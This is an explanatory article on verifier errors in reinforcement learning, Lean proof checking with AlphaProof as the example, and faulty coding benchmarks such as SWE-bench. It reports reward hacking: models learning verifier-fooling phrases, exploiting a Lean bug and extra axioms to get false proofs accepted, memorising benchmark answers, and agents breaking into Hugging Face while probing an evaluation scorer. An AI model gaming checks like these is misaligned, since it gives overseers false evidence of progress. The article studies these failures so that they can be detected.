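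A false-pass rate of 1% is optimistic for some verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. In one study, on a set of competition mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A language-model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. If the language-model checker had the same error rates on problems that the model being trained solves 1% of the time, about 2.5% of the accepted answers would be correct.

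A verifier's error rates may well rise as problems get harder and models get better. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and recommends remeasuring the error rates whenever the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that worked without reference answers and whose false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model it was checking got stronger. It also rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter.

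Developers can't fix checker errors just by making a verifier reject more answers, because on a hard problem a false rejection may discard the only correct answer in hundreds of attempts.

### Random errors

Training can still move a model in the right direction when only a small share of the accepted answers are correct, though the model learns more slowly. In the bottom row of the table, correct answers always pass and a wrong answer passes only once in a hundred tries, so on average training favours the correct answers. The wrong answers that pass may all be different, in which case the boost one of them gets is outweighed by the penalties it gets later.

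According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), if a verifier's errors are random, the model's accuracy rises as long as the verifier is more likely to pass a correct answer than a wrong one, and falls if the reverse is true. If both are equally likely to pass, the scores carry no information about which answers are correct, and the model drifts.

Plesner and colleagues tested how random checker errors affect an 8-billion-parameter model learning to write short programs. They reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of groups. The average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training with accurate results when they reversed up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

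These errors were also mild. Reversing the rewards in a whole group flips the sign of each advantage, so one reversed group roughly cancels one correctly graded group. With 20% of groups reversed, 60% of the expected update remains. The experiment also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so no particular wrong answer passed reliably.

Wrong answer keys have a different effect, because they reward the same mistake every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) argue that earlier researchers overestimated how well training tolerates wrong keys, because many of the supposedly wrong answers in their data were right. After rechecking the data, they found that models trained on keys confirmed to be wrong did 8–10% worse on mathematics benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi reconcile this with the more reassuring studies by distinguishing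 random errors from persistent ones, and conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency.

### Errors a model can learn to exploit

Egashira and colleagues provide the clearest controlled evidence for that conclusion. They chose decimal sums because a program can check the answers exactly, then deliberately added errors to the checker. Some errors were random, while others followed a rule, such as passing any answer that contained the word "Certainly" or "python". They trained two models for up to 500 steps, then measured how often each solved 500 new sums on the first attempt.

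| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B (%) | OLMo3-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

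Random errors did fairly little harm, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Errors that followed a rule did much more harm. The two trigger words had very different effects.

With "Certainly", the models learned to open with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Soon almost every answer passed, so the answers in each group all got the same score and learning stopped. With "python", training rewarded the models for writing something that looked like a Python program followed by an invented output, which ruined the arithmetic. One such answer gave −33.054 for the sum quoted earlier, whose correct answer is 79.637.

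The team then tried dozens of three-word trigger phrases, each in a separate training run. The outcome depended mostly on how common a phrase was at the start of training and whether answers containing it tended to be right. Rewarding "reason step by", a common phrase that appeared more often in poor answers, reduced OLMo's success rate to 2%, because the model began repeating its instructions instead of solving the sum. Rewarding "let me verify", which also appeared more often in poor answers but was about half as common overall, did almost no harm. The model dropped the phrase while learning to answer correctly.

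A verifier's error rate before training can therefore be a poor predictor of how much it will harm the model. In another run, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer instead of both. It made fewer errors at the start, yet the models ended up worse, probably because the rule consistently pushed their answers in one direction.

False rejections that follow a rule are often easier to get around. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving.

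These were artificial errors in a simple task. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in a set of short programming problems, and published the main predictions and analysis before running the experiment. Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, one rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using about a hundred different tests per problem. The training was otherwise identical, with five runs of 400 steps for each version.

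The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new problems the two versions finished only 0.20 points apart (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded answers that had passed the original tests but failed the larger set, and confirmed bugs in about 48% of them. These false passes did little measurable damage to what the model learned.

They also did not become more common during training. The untrained model already made the same mistakes, and in the largest category of error all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no single trick to learn. The model may also have been too small, and 400 steps too few, for one to emerge. The training score alone would have overstated the model's progress by more than eight points.

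Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest in *Wrong the Same Way* why results like these differ. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications, with a verifier that accepted the right product and one wrong answer for each problem. They kept the false-pass rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Because a model uses the same weights for every problem, rewarding the answer "97" on one multiplication problem makes "97" slightly more likely on the others. If the checker rejects "97" on those problems, the penalties make it less likely again, but if the checker accepts it there too, the rewards add up.

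At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, this fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but averaged 16% when all 64 problems shared one. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second. The fall to 2.5% is reliable, but the rise to 16% is uncertain because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and half of them ended below the starting level. With a learning rate three times as high, wrong answers took over in all ten runs with the shared error. This is only a toy experiment, but it fits the pattern that an error that works on every problem can spread during training, while scattered errors tend to cancel out.

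### Training as a search for false passes

The formula for false passes treats f as a constant, but f can rise during training. Each step makes the wrong answers that passed more likely, so the next step samples more of them. In the experiment where Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. A false-pass rate measured before training reflects the mistakes the model makes by accident, so it is a poor predictor of the ones the model will learn to make.

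The result is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Rewarding this behaviour is enough to produce it, even if the model has no intent to cheat. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the verifier was a language model that could be fooled by phrases that usually introduce reasoning. By the end, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

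Models can also exploit rule-based checkers. In one kind of logic puzzle, the model has to work out a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the labels come out right. Trained models often listed each example's label instead of finding the rule. Formal proof checkers have a similar limit because they confirm only that a proof establishes the statement as written, which may not be what its author meant.

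Models can also investigate the scorer outside training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In August, the research organisation METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

A developer can't detect reward hacking from the verifier's scores alone. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of a model's answers early in training and 80% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward has gone up by a third, but the share of all answers that are correct has fallen from 54% to 48%.

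*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that even a complete record of training cannot reveal the verifier's errors if the verifier's verdicts are its only information about correctness. The record would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. A developer can get more information by reading some of the answers or running a better check on them. Moya and colleagues use such audits to correct the training itself. In their test on a language model, correctness had been falling while the reward rose, and the audits reversed the fall in correctness.

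The amount of independent checking a run needs depends on the verifier's error. Egashira and colleagues used an accurate verifier in place of their faulty one at regular intervals. When the trigger word was "Certainly", doing this every ten steps repaired most of the damage. With "python", performance still collapsed at that rate, and they had to use the accurate verifier every second step to prevent it. Even then, the models in most cases kept using the trigger word, but they learned to give correct answers along with it.

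## Proof assistants as judges of mathematics

Egashira and colleagues could repair their damaged training runs because decimal arithmetic has an accurate verifier. The nearest equivalent for the rest of mathematics is a proof assistant. Most of the AI research described here uses Lean, a proof assistant in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a formal language.

### How Lean checks a proof

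Take a very small theorem: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. Its formal statement in Lean is

`theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P`

The symbol ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". Prop is Lean's name for the type of mathematical statements.

People usually prove a theorem in Lean by entering tactics, which are commands that each change the proof state. The proof state lists the hypotheses available so far and the goals that remain. Four tactics are enough here:

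| Tactic | Proof state afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | Goal: for all P and Q, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| `intro P Q h` | Hypothesis h: P ∧ Q. Goal: Q ∧ P |
| `constructor` | Same hypothesis. Two goals: Q, and P |
| `exact h.2` (use the second half of h) | One goal left: P |
| `exact h.1` (use the first half of h) | No goals left |

While the user works, the tactics build a second object called a proof term. For this theorem it can be as short as `fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`, a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in reverse order. Lean treats a statement as a type, similar to the types for numbers and text in programming languages, and treats a proof as a term of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the term has the right type.

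A small part of Lean called the kernel checks each proof. It rejects any wrong proof term a tactic builds, however long, ingenious or buggy the tactic is. Like a Sudoku checker, the kernel needs no stored solution.

### How AlphaProof learned

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-documented system that learned mathematics from feedback from the Lean proof assistant. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) gave the details in *Nature* in November 2025, but the version that attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad dates from July 2024.

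The system is built around a neural network with 3 billion parameters. The network takes a proof state as input and outputs tactics to try, along with an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics.

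To improve by trial and error, AlphaProof needed many different statements to practise on, whereas a chess program can start every game from the same position. Experts had written very few problems in Lean, so the team trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, a task known as autoformalization.

Experts first translated about 2,500 problems by hand. Later, the translator practised on problems that already had a trusted Lean version, and a low-compute version of AlphaProof tried to prove that each new translation was equivalent to the trusted one. Successful translations became training examples, which eventually numbered about 70,000. The translator produced many versions of each problem, turning about 1 million informal problems into about 80 million formal ones.

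Many of those translations were wrong. Lean experts accepted 60% of the translator's work on 50 representative Olympiad problems, and only a third of its work in combinatorics.

The main training repeated this loop:

1. A program called the matchmaker picks a statement and decides at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove it or disprove it.
2. AlphaProof searches for a proof, with a computing budget that grows after recent failures on that statement.
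3. Lean executes each proposed tactic, discards invalid ones, and confirms any finished proof or disproof.
4. The network trains on the successes, learning to predict the tactics that worked and the number of steps that remained. It learns nothing from failed attempts.

The matchmaker gives high priority to statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and low priority to those AlphaProof always proves or never solves. This keeps the practice informative. Developers using GRPO look for problems with mixed results for the same reason.

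AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, so a shorter proof has a higher total reward. If a goal splits into parts, only the longest branch counts toward the total. The proof of the small theorem above uses four tactics, but each branch has three (`intro`, `constructor` and one `exact`), so the total is −3. Counting only the longest branch encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

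The search builds a tree in which each node is a proof state and each branch a tactic. To choose which branch to follow from a state, it picks the tactic with the highest value of

γ^(n−1) + c · p · √N / (Nₐ + 1).

Here n is the estimated number of tactics still needed, p is the network's adjusted probability for the tactic, N is the number of earlier visits to all tactics in this state, and Nₐ is the number of visits to this one. The constant γ is below 1, so the first term favours tactics that seem close to completing the proof. The second term favours promising tactics that the search has hardly tried, and c sets its weight. If a goal has split into several parts, the search favours the part that looks hardest, because every part must be proved and work on the easy ones could be wasted if the hard one fails.

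AlphaProof can also continue training after it has seen the problem it has to solve. Over repeated rounds, Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of that problem, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. AlphaProof then runs its usual training loop on the variants and the original together. The variants are too new to have an answer key, but Lean can check attempts at all of them.

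### What AlphaProof achieved

Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). The main training took another 80,000, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for 20 days.

The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved on three tests as it used more computation per problem. MiniF2F contains mainly high-school competition problems, and formal-imo contains past Olympiad problems other than geometry. The PutnamBench test set contains undergraduate competition problems that the team kept out of training.

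| Computing per problem | miniF2F (%) | formal-imo (%) | PutnamBench test set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The strongest earlier system in the comparison scored 43.4% on miniF2F. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which came out after the 2024 Olympiad, scored 88.9% on miniF2F but only 5.3% on the PutnamBench test set. The miniF2F figures come from different versions of the test, so the PutnamBench comparison is more useful.

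Doubling the PutnamBench score took 360,000 times as much computing per problem, but the main training made search more efficient. With 300 search steps, the final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems, a rate earlier versions could not match even with far more search.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

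People and other software did some of the work. Experts translated the five problems into Lean by hand. Four of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers and AlphaProof disproved most of the wrong ones. Each successful proof then took two to three days, much longer than contestants had.

AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems, and on formal-imo it solved 20.3% of combinatorics problems compared with 72.6% of algebra problems. The translator was also weakest in combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had less suitable practice there. Combinatorics may also be harder for this kind of search.

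### From competitions to open problems

AlphaProof's training used Lean's verdict on a complete proof, but Lean can also locate the first faulty tactic. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) adds this information to GRPO, which otherwise gives every part of a failed proof the same penalty. Tactics before the first error get one score, and the faulty tactic and everything after it get another. A group of proof attempts can then provide a training signal even if they all fail.

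The improvement was small. With 64 attempts per problem, one 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on miniF2F and stayed at about 19% on ProofNet, a set of textbook problems. A finer reward can also credit tactics that are valid but bring the proof no closer to completion.

The larger advance has come from general-purpose models that write mathematics in ordinary language and may then translate it into Lean. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. It also reports that on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical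 computer science.

OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 math problems, and most results came from a fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. OpenAI says it expanded these tests because its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

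Most of the manuscripts apparently come without Lean proofs. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reports that 162 of 722 were verified in Lean. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results appeared without full verification. The two figures may count different things, since one result can have several manuscripts.

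Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign, so either nobody had checked the faulty argument in Lean or the formal version differed from the manuscript.

Independent checking had hardly begun in the first days after publication. The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the results, according to International Business Times Australia, and mathematicians had not confirmed the main claims.

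### The Navier–Stokes claim

An earlier result from OpenAI has received closer attention. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, but mathematicians don't know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. This famous question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of them.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution on 8 September, with a written proof and a Lean formalization. The proof describes a flow that develops a singularity, a point where the velocity becomes infinite in finite time. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once. OpenAI says they reached the solution after 88 hours and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17.

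Some of the press, including Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), quickly treated the result as a solution. Two weeks later, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Reporting on the October manuscripts, Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* still called the result a "proposed solution". Experts therefore seem to think the proof is right, but it has not yet been formally accepted.

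The written proof is 166 pages long, but a mathematician can confirm the result without following it if Lean accepts the formal proof with no extra assumptions. The mathematician then only needs to check that the formal statement and its definitions express the problem correctly.

Matching a Lean statement to the original problem still takes care. OpenAI claims to have proved statements C and D in the Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem. Both concern flows that break down, and both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. A proof that uses such a force doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without one. If the Lean statement left out the requirement that the force be smooth, it would describe a different problem, possibly a much easier one.

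### What the kernel does not certify

The kernel cannot check fidelity, the match between a formal statement and the question it is meant to express. In their ICML paper *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for failures of fidelity and other faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks. People have repeatedly copied and corrected these benchmarks, so the audit covered 13 variants with about 10,000 problems, many of them duplicates.

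Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings. Most were warnings about risky expressions, such as a division where the divisor might be zero, and many of those are harmless. But in 398 cases the checkers certified a defect mechanically, for example by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

Of those 398 defects, 208 are in the benchmark ProverBench, mostly because its files contain axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Another 141 are in FormalMath, which has 5,560 problems. Neither count gives the full error rate, because a program can't detect most mistranslations. But the counts show that a benchmark can be unreliable even when Lean checks the answers.

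One FormalMath problem defines M as the set of all numbers of the form a² + 1 and N as the set of all numbers of the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to prove that N contains every member of M and at least one other number.

This is true in ordinary arithmetic. The second expression equals (b − 2)² + 1, so N contains 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, while M contains 2, 5, 10 and so on. But the Lean version uses natural numbers, which can't be negative, and Lean defines the result of subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one as 0. The first few values of b then give:

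| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

The number 2 is now in M but not in N, so the formal statement is false. No prover can solve it, and every attempt will count as a failure on the benchmark.

Another FormalMath problem errs in the opposite direction. It concerns a sequence in which, for every positive whole number n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides the nth term. The Lean version leaves out "positive" and so includes n = 0. Lean gives 0 an empty list of divisors, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis therefore implies that 0 equals 1, from which anything follows, so a prover can solve the problem without doing any of the intended number theory.

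Such mistakes can raise or lower scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems with certified defects. Two provers had solved none of the faulty versions, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. By contrast, provers scored lower on ProofNet after other researchers repaired statements that were too weak. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and their effects can partly cancel, so a plausible total score is not evidence that its problems are sound.

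The same thing happens with open problems. The paper describes a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős whose formal version was weaker than the one he intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of the formal version.

### Proofs that were never checked

Even a perfect formal statement gives no protection if the kernel never checks the proof. Lean users write `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean normally warns that the theorem is unfinished. In versions before 4.20.0, the `apply?` tactic could insert a hidden placeholder. If the proof also contained a certain type error, Lean stopped before sending the theorem to the kernel and reported no problem.

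Ammanamanchi and colleagues found at least three claimed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that depended on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. Lean's developers have since fixed it.

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) found more such proofs by auditing the assumptions behind every proof that compiled. They ran a 7-billion-parameter version of the same prover on PutnamBench. When it wrote complete proofs without search, the audit removed 4 false successes at 32 attempts per problem and 8 at 128. When a tree search guided the attempts, the audit removed 11 and 19 at the same attempt counts. Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search itself, but in both cases more attempts led to more false successes.

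All of these proofs had compiled and passed the usual scan for the word "sorry". The audit caught them by listing what each theorem ultimately depended on, which included the axiom Lean uses for missing proofs.

### Repairing the check

Several precautions can prevent false successes of this kind:

- **Fix the statement in advance.** The evaluator should confirm that the prover has proved the original statement and has not altered it. The file should also state the problem with Lean's `proof_wanted` command. If it uses `sorry` instead, Lean adds the unproved theorem to its known facts, and a prover can cite it as its own proof.
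- **Limit the axioms.** AlphaProof's final check allowed only the three standard axioms built into Lean. A strict evaluator also bans `native_decide`, a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler, since compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.
- **Check again separately.** The AlphaProof team ran every finished proof through the standard Lean program outside the training system. Lean's community has also released a tool called comparator, which checks proofs against a conservative list of axioms.
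- **Record the versions.** Lean and Mathlib change often, and the same file may stop working or change its meaning in a later version.

Fidelity is harder to repair because someone has to compare the formal statement with the original. Language models can help, but they raise many false alarms. In a test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so people still had to make the final decision.

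*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for mistranslated problems. If a problem has only one answer, as many do, but Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal statement must be wrong. For example, one problem asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The Lean translation required only a number that divides 12, so a prover could establish both 3 and 6.

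This test flagged 1.8% of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol translated, and at least 6.1% of those from smaller open-weight translators. Both figures are lower bounds on the mistranslation rate, because the test misses the many mistranslations that still allow only one answer, which may be the wrong one.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, address fidelity when Lean is used to check a proof in ordinary language. Their system breaks the proof into small claims and has a language model score how well each Lean translation preserves the hypotheses, the conclusion and the overall meaning. The combined score is

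√(hypotheses × conclusion) × overall meaning.

Because the scores are multiplied, a translation with the right conclusion but none of the right hypotheses gets 0. The system counts Lean's result as evidence only if the translation scores well, so it still relies on a fallible model to decide when to trust Lean. On 350 Olympiad-style problems, the system correctly located the first error, or confirmed that there was none, 81.43% of the time, compared with 72.29% when the same model judged the proofs directly.

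### Why training tolerates bad translations

A mistranslated problem can ruin a test but do no harm in training. AlphaProof learned from 80 million formal statements even though its translator got about 40% of Olympiad problems wrong. Hubert and colleagues explain that a statement that doesn't match the original problem is still a valid exercise, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it.

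If the false statement about M and N had come up in AlphaProof's training, AlphaProof could have disproved it with the number 2 as a counterexample. Lean would have verified the disproof, and the network would have learned from correct reasoning. On a benchmark that accepts only proofs, a prover is certain to fail on the same statement, so its score understates its ability.

A mistranslated problem can still be used for training, which requires only a correct verdict on the statement the model attempted. In a benchmark, the statement must also match the known problem it is supposed to represent, such as an Olympiad question. The AlphaProof team accordingly used machine translations for nearly all of its training but had experts write its tests in Lean.

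This tolerance has limits. If developers mean to reward a model for answering the original question, the faulty candy problem will lead them to reward the answer 6 as well as 3. A collection dominated by contradictory hypotheses would mostly teach a model to look for contradictions. A bug like the one in `apply?` damages training as well as measurement, because Lean's verdict is then wrong. This matters most on hard problems, where genuine proofs are rare.

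### What a correct proof leaves open

The kernel gives the same verdict on the small theorem about P and Q as on a solution to a Millennium problem, so its verdict can't be used to decide which of 722 manuscripts deserves a mathematician's time or who deserves credit for a result. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that mathematicians in a dispute with OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes result had published Lean proofs of their own.

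Hubert and colleagues regard mathematical taste as an open research question. AlphaProof worked with a fixed library of concepts, but research also involves inventing new ones. A new definition can't be proved correct, and its value depends on what other people can do with it.

Mathematicians also read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere. The Navier–Stokes proof has so far been disappointing in this respect. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

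A reward for short formal proofs doesn't encourage that kind of explanation. The small theorem can also be proved with `intro P Q h` followed by `simp [h]`, which tells Lean to simplify the goal using h. This proof is shorter than the one in the table and earns −2 instead of −3 under AlphaProof's scoring, but it doesn't show the reader that the theorem can be proved by swapping two halves.

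## Compilers, tests and measured performance as judges of code

A proof assistant can also check proofs about computer programs, but few programs come with such proofs. Developers usually rely on evidence that is easier to get. They check that the code compiles, run tests on it, compare it with a program they already trust, or measure how fast it runs.

### A function that passes its tests

A derangement is a rearrangement of a list in which every item moves. [1, 2, 0] is a derangement of [0, 1, 2], but [0, 2, 1] isn't, because 0 stays first. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, once had a bug in the code that generates derangements. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, use that bug to argue for formal proofs. Reduced to its core, the faulty check looks like this:

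```python
def accepts(original: list[int], candidate: list[int]) -> bool:
    baseline = sorted(original)
    return all(c != b for c, b in zip(candidate, baseline))
```

The function should accept a candidate only if it differs from the original list in every position, but it compares the candidate with a sorted copy of that list.

The function passes a compiler or type checker because it takes two lists of whole numbers and returns a true-or-false value. Tests on [0, 1, 2] also give the correct result for all six possible candidates, because that list is already sorted. The bug appears only when the original list is out of order. If both lists are [1, 0], nothing has moved and the function should return false. But the sorted copy is [0, 1], which differs from the candidate in both positions, so the function returns true.

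| Check | What a pass establishes | Result for this function |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | The program is well formed and its types agree | Passes |
| Unit tests | Correct output on inputs that someone chose | Passes if every test uses a sorted list |
| Comparison with a reference program | The same output as a trusted program on every input tried | Fails on 16 of the 36 pairs of three-item lists |
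| Measured speed or cost | How the program performed on one machine and set of inputs | Gives a time whether or not the answers are right |
| Formal proof | The program meets a written specification on every input | No proof exists, and [1, 0] refutes the claim |

A reference program can be slow as long as it is correct. Here, comparing its outputs with the tested program's on random inputs would expose the bug almost at once. If a program is wrong on a share ε of inputs, the chance that it passes k random tests is (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε at 16/36, ten tests would miss the bug about 3 times in 1,000. Rarer bugs are much harder to catch. Amrollahi and colleagues calculate that a program wrong on one input in 10,000 has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests.

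A famous bug in Java's standard library went unnoticed for nearly a decade. The library's binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, computed the midpoint as (lo + hi) / 2. The sum overflows if it exceeds 2,147,483,647, the largest number a 32-bit integer can hold, which can happen only with a list of more than a billion items. Trying to prove the code correct would have exposed the bug, but only if the specification used machine integers. A proof using Lean's natural numbers would have succeeded despite the bug, because those numbers have no upper limit.

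Some benchmarks now use an existing program as the reference. In ProgramBench, a model can run a finished program and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reported in mid-2026 that the best model had reproduced 3% of the 200 programs closely enough to pass 95% of their tests. A reference program saves people from writing out the right answers, but a perfect copy also reproduces the original's bugs.

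*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a study of models rewarded for writing fast code, reports that changing how the timer was calibrated moved the absolute scores substantially but left the ranking of training runs stable. Speed scores are therefore safer for comparing programs under the same conditions than for quoting on their own.

### Two audits of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark built from the tests that programmers write for their own projects. Each problem comes from an issue that people reported and then fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix. Its change must pass the tests for the fix and those for the rest of the program, none of which the model sees.

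In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported in February that many faults had survived that review. The company audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

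- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded one particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description never asked for. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
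- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may not have existed.

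OpenAI also found signs that models had trained on the answers. It had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when it was given only the problem's identification number. Memorization helps most on faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While reasoning about one of them, it recalled a parameter from a later release of the software, and the hidden tests required that parameter. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered.

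Auditing failures mostly finds false rejections, so finding false passes requires running extra tests on the solutions that passed. Amrollahi and colleagues list several efforts to do this. One added tests to HumanEval, an older set of short programming problems, and about a third of the solutions that had passed then failed. Another used a language model to write more tests for SWE-bench and exposed 92 wrong solutions.

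OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and by July 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents working with a researcher confirmed that 200 of them were broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel of five engineers per task confirmed 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Nobody reviewed the unflagged tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

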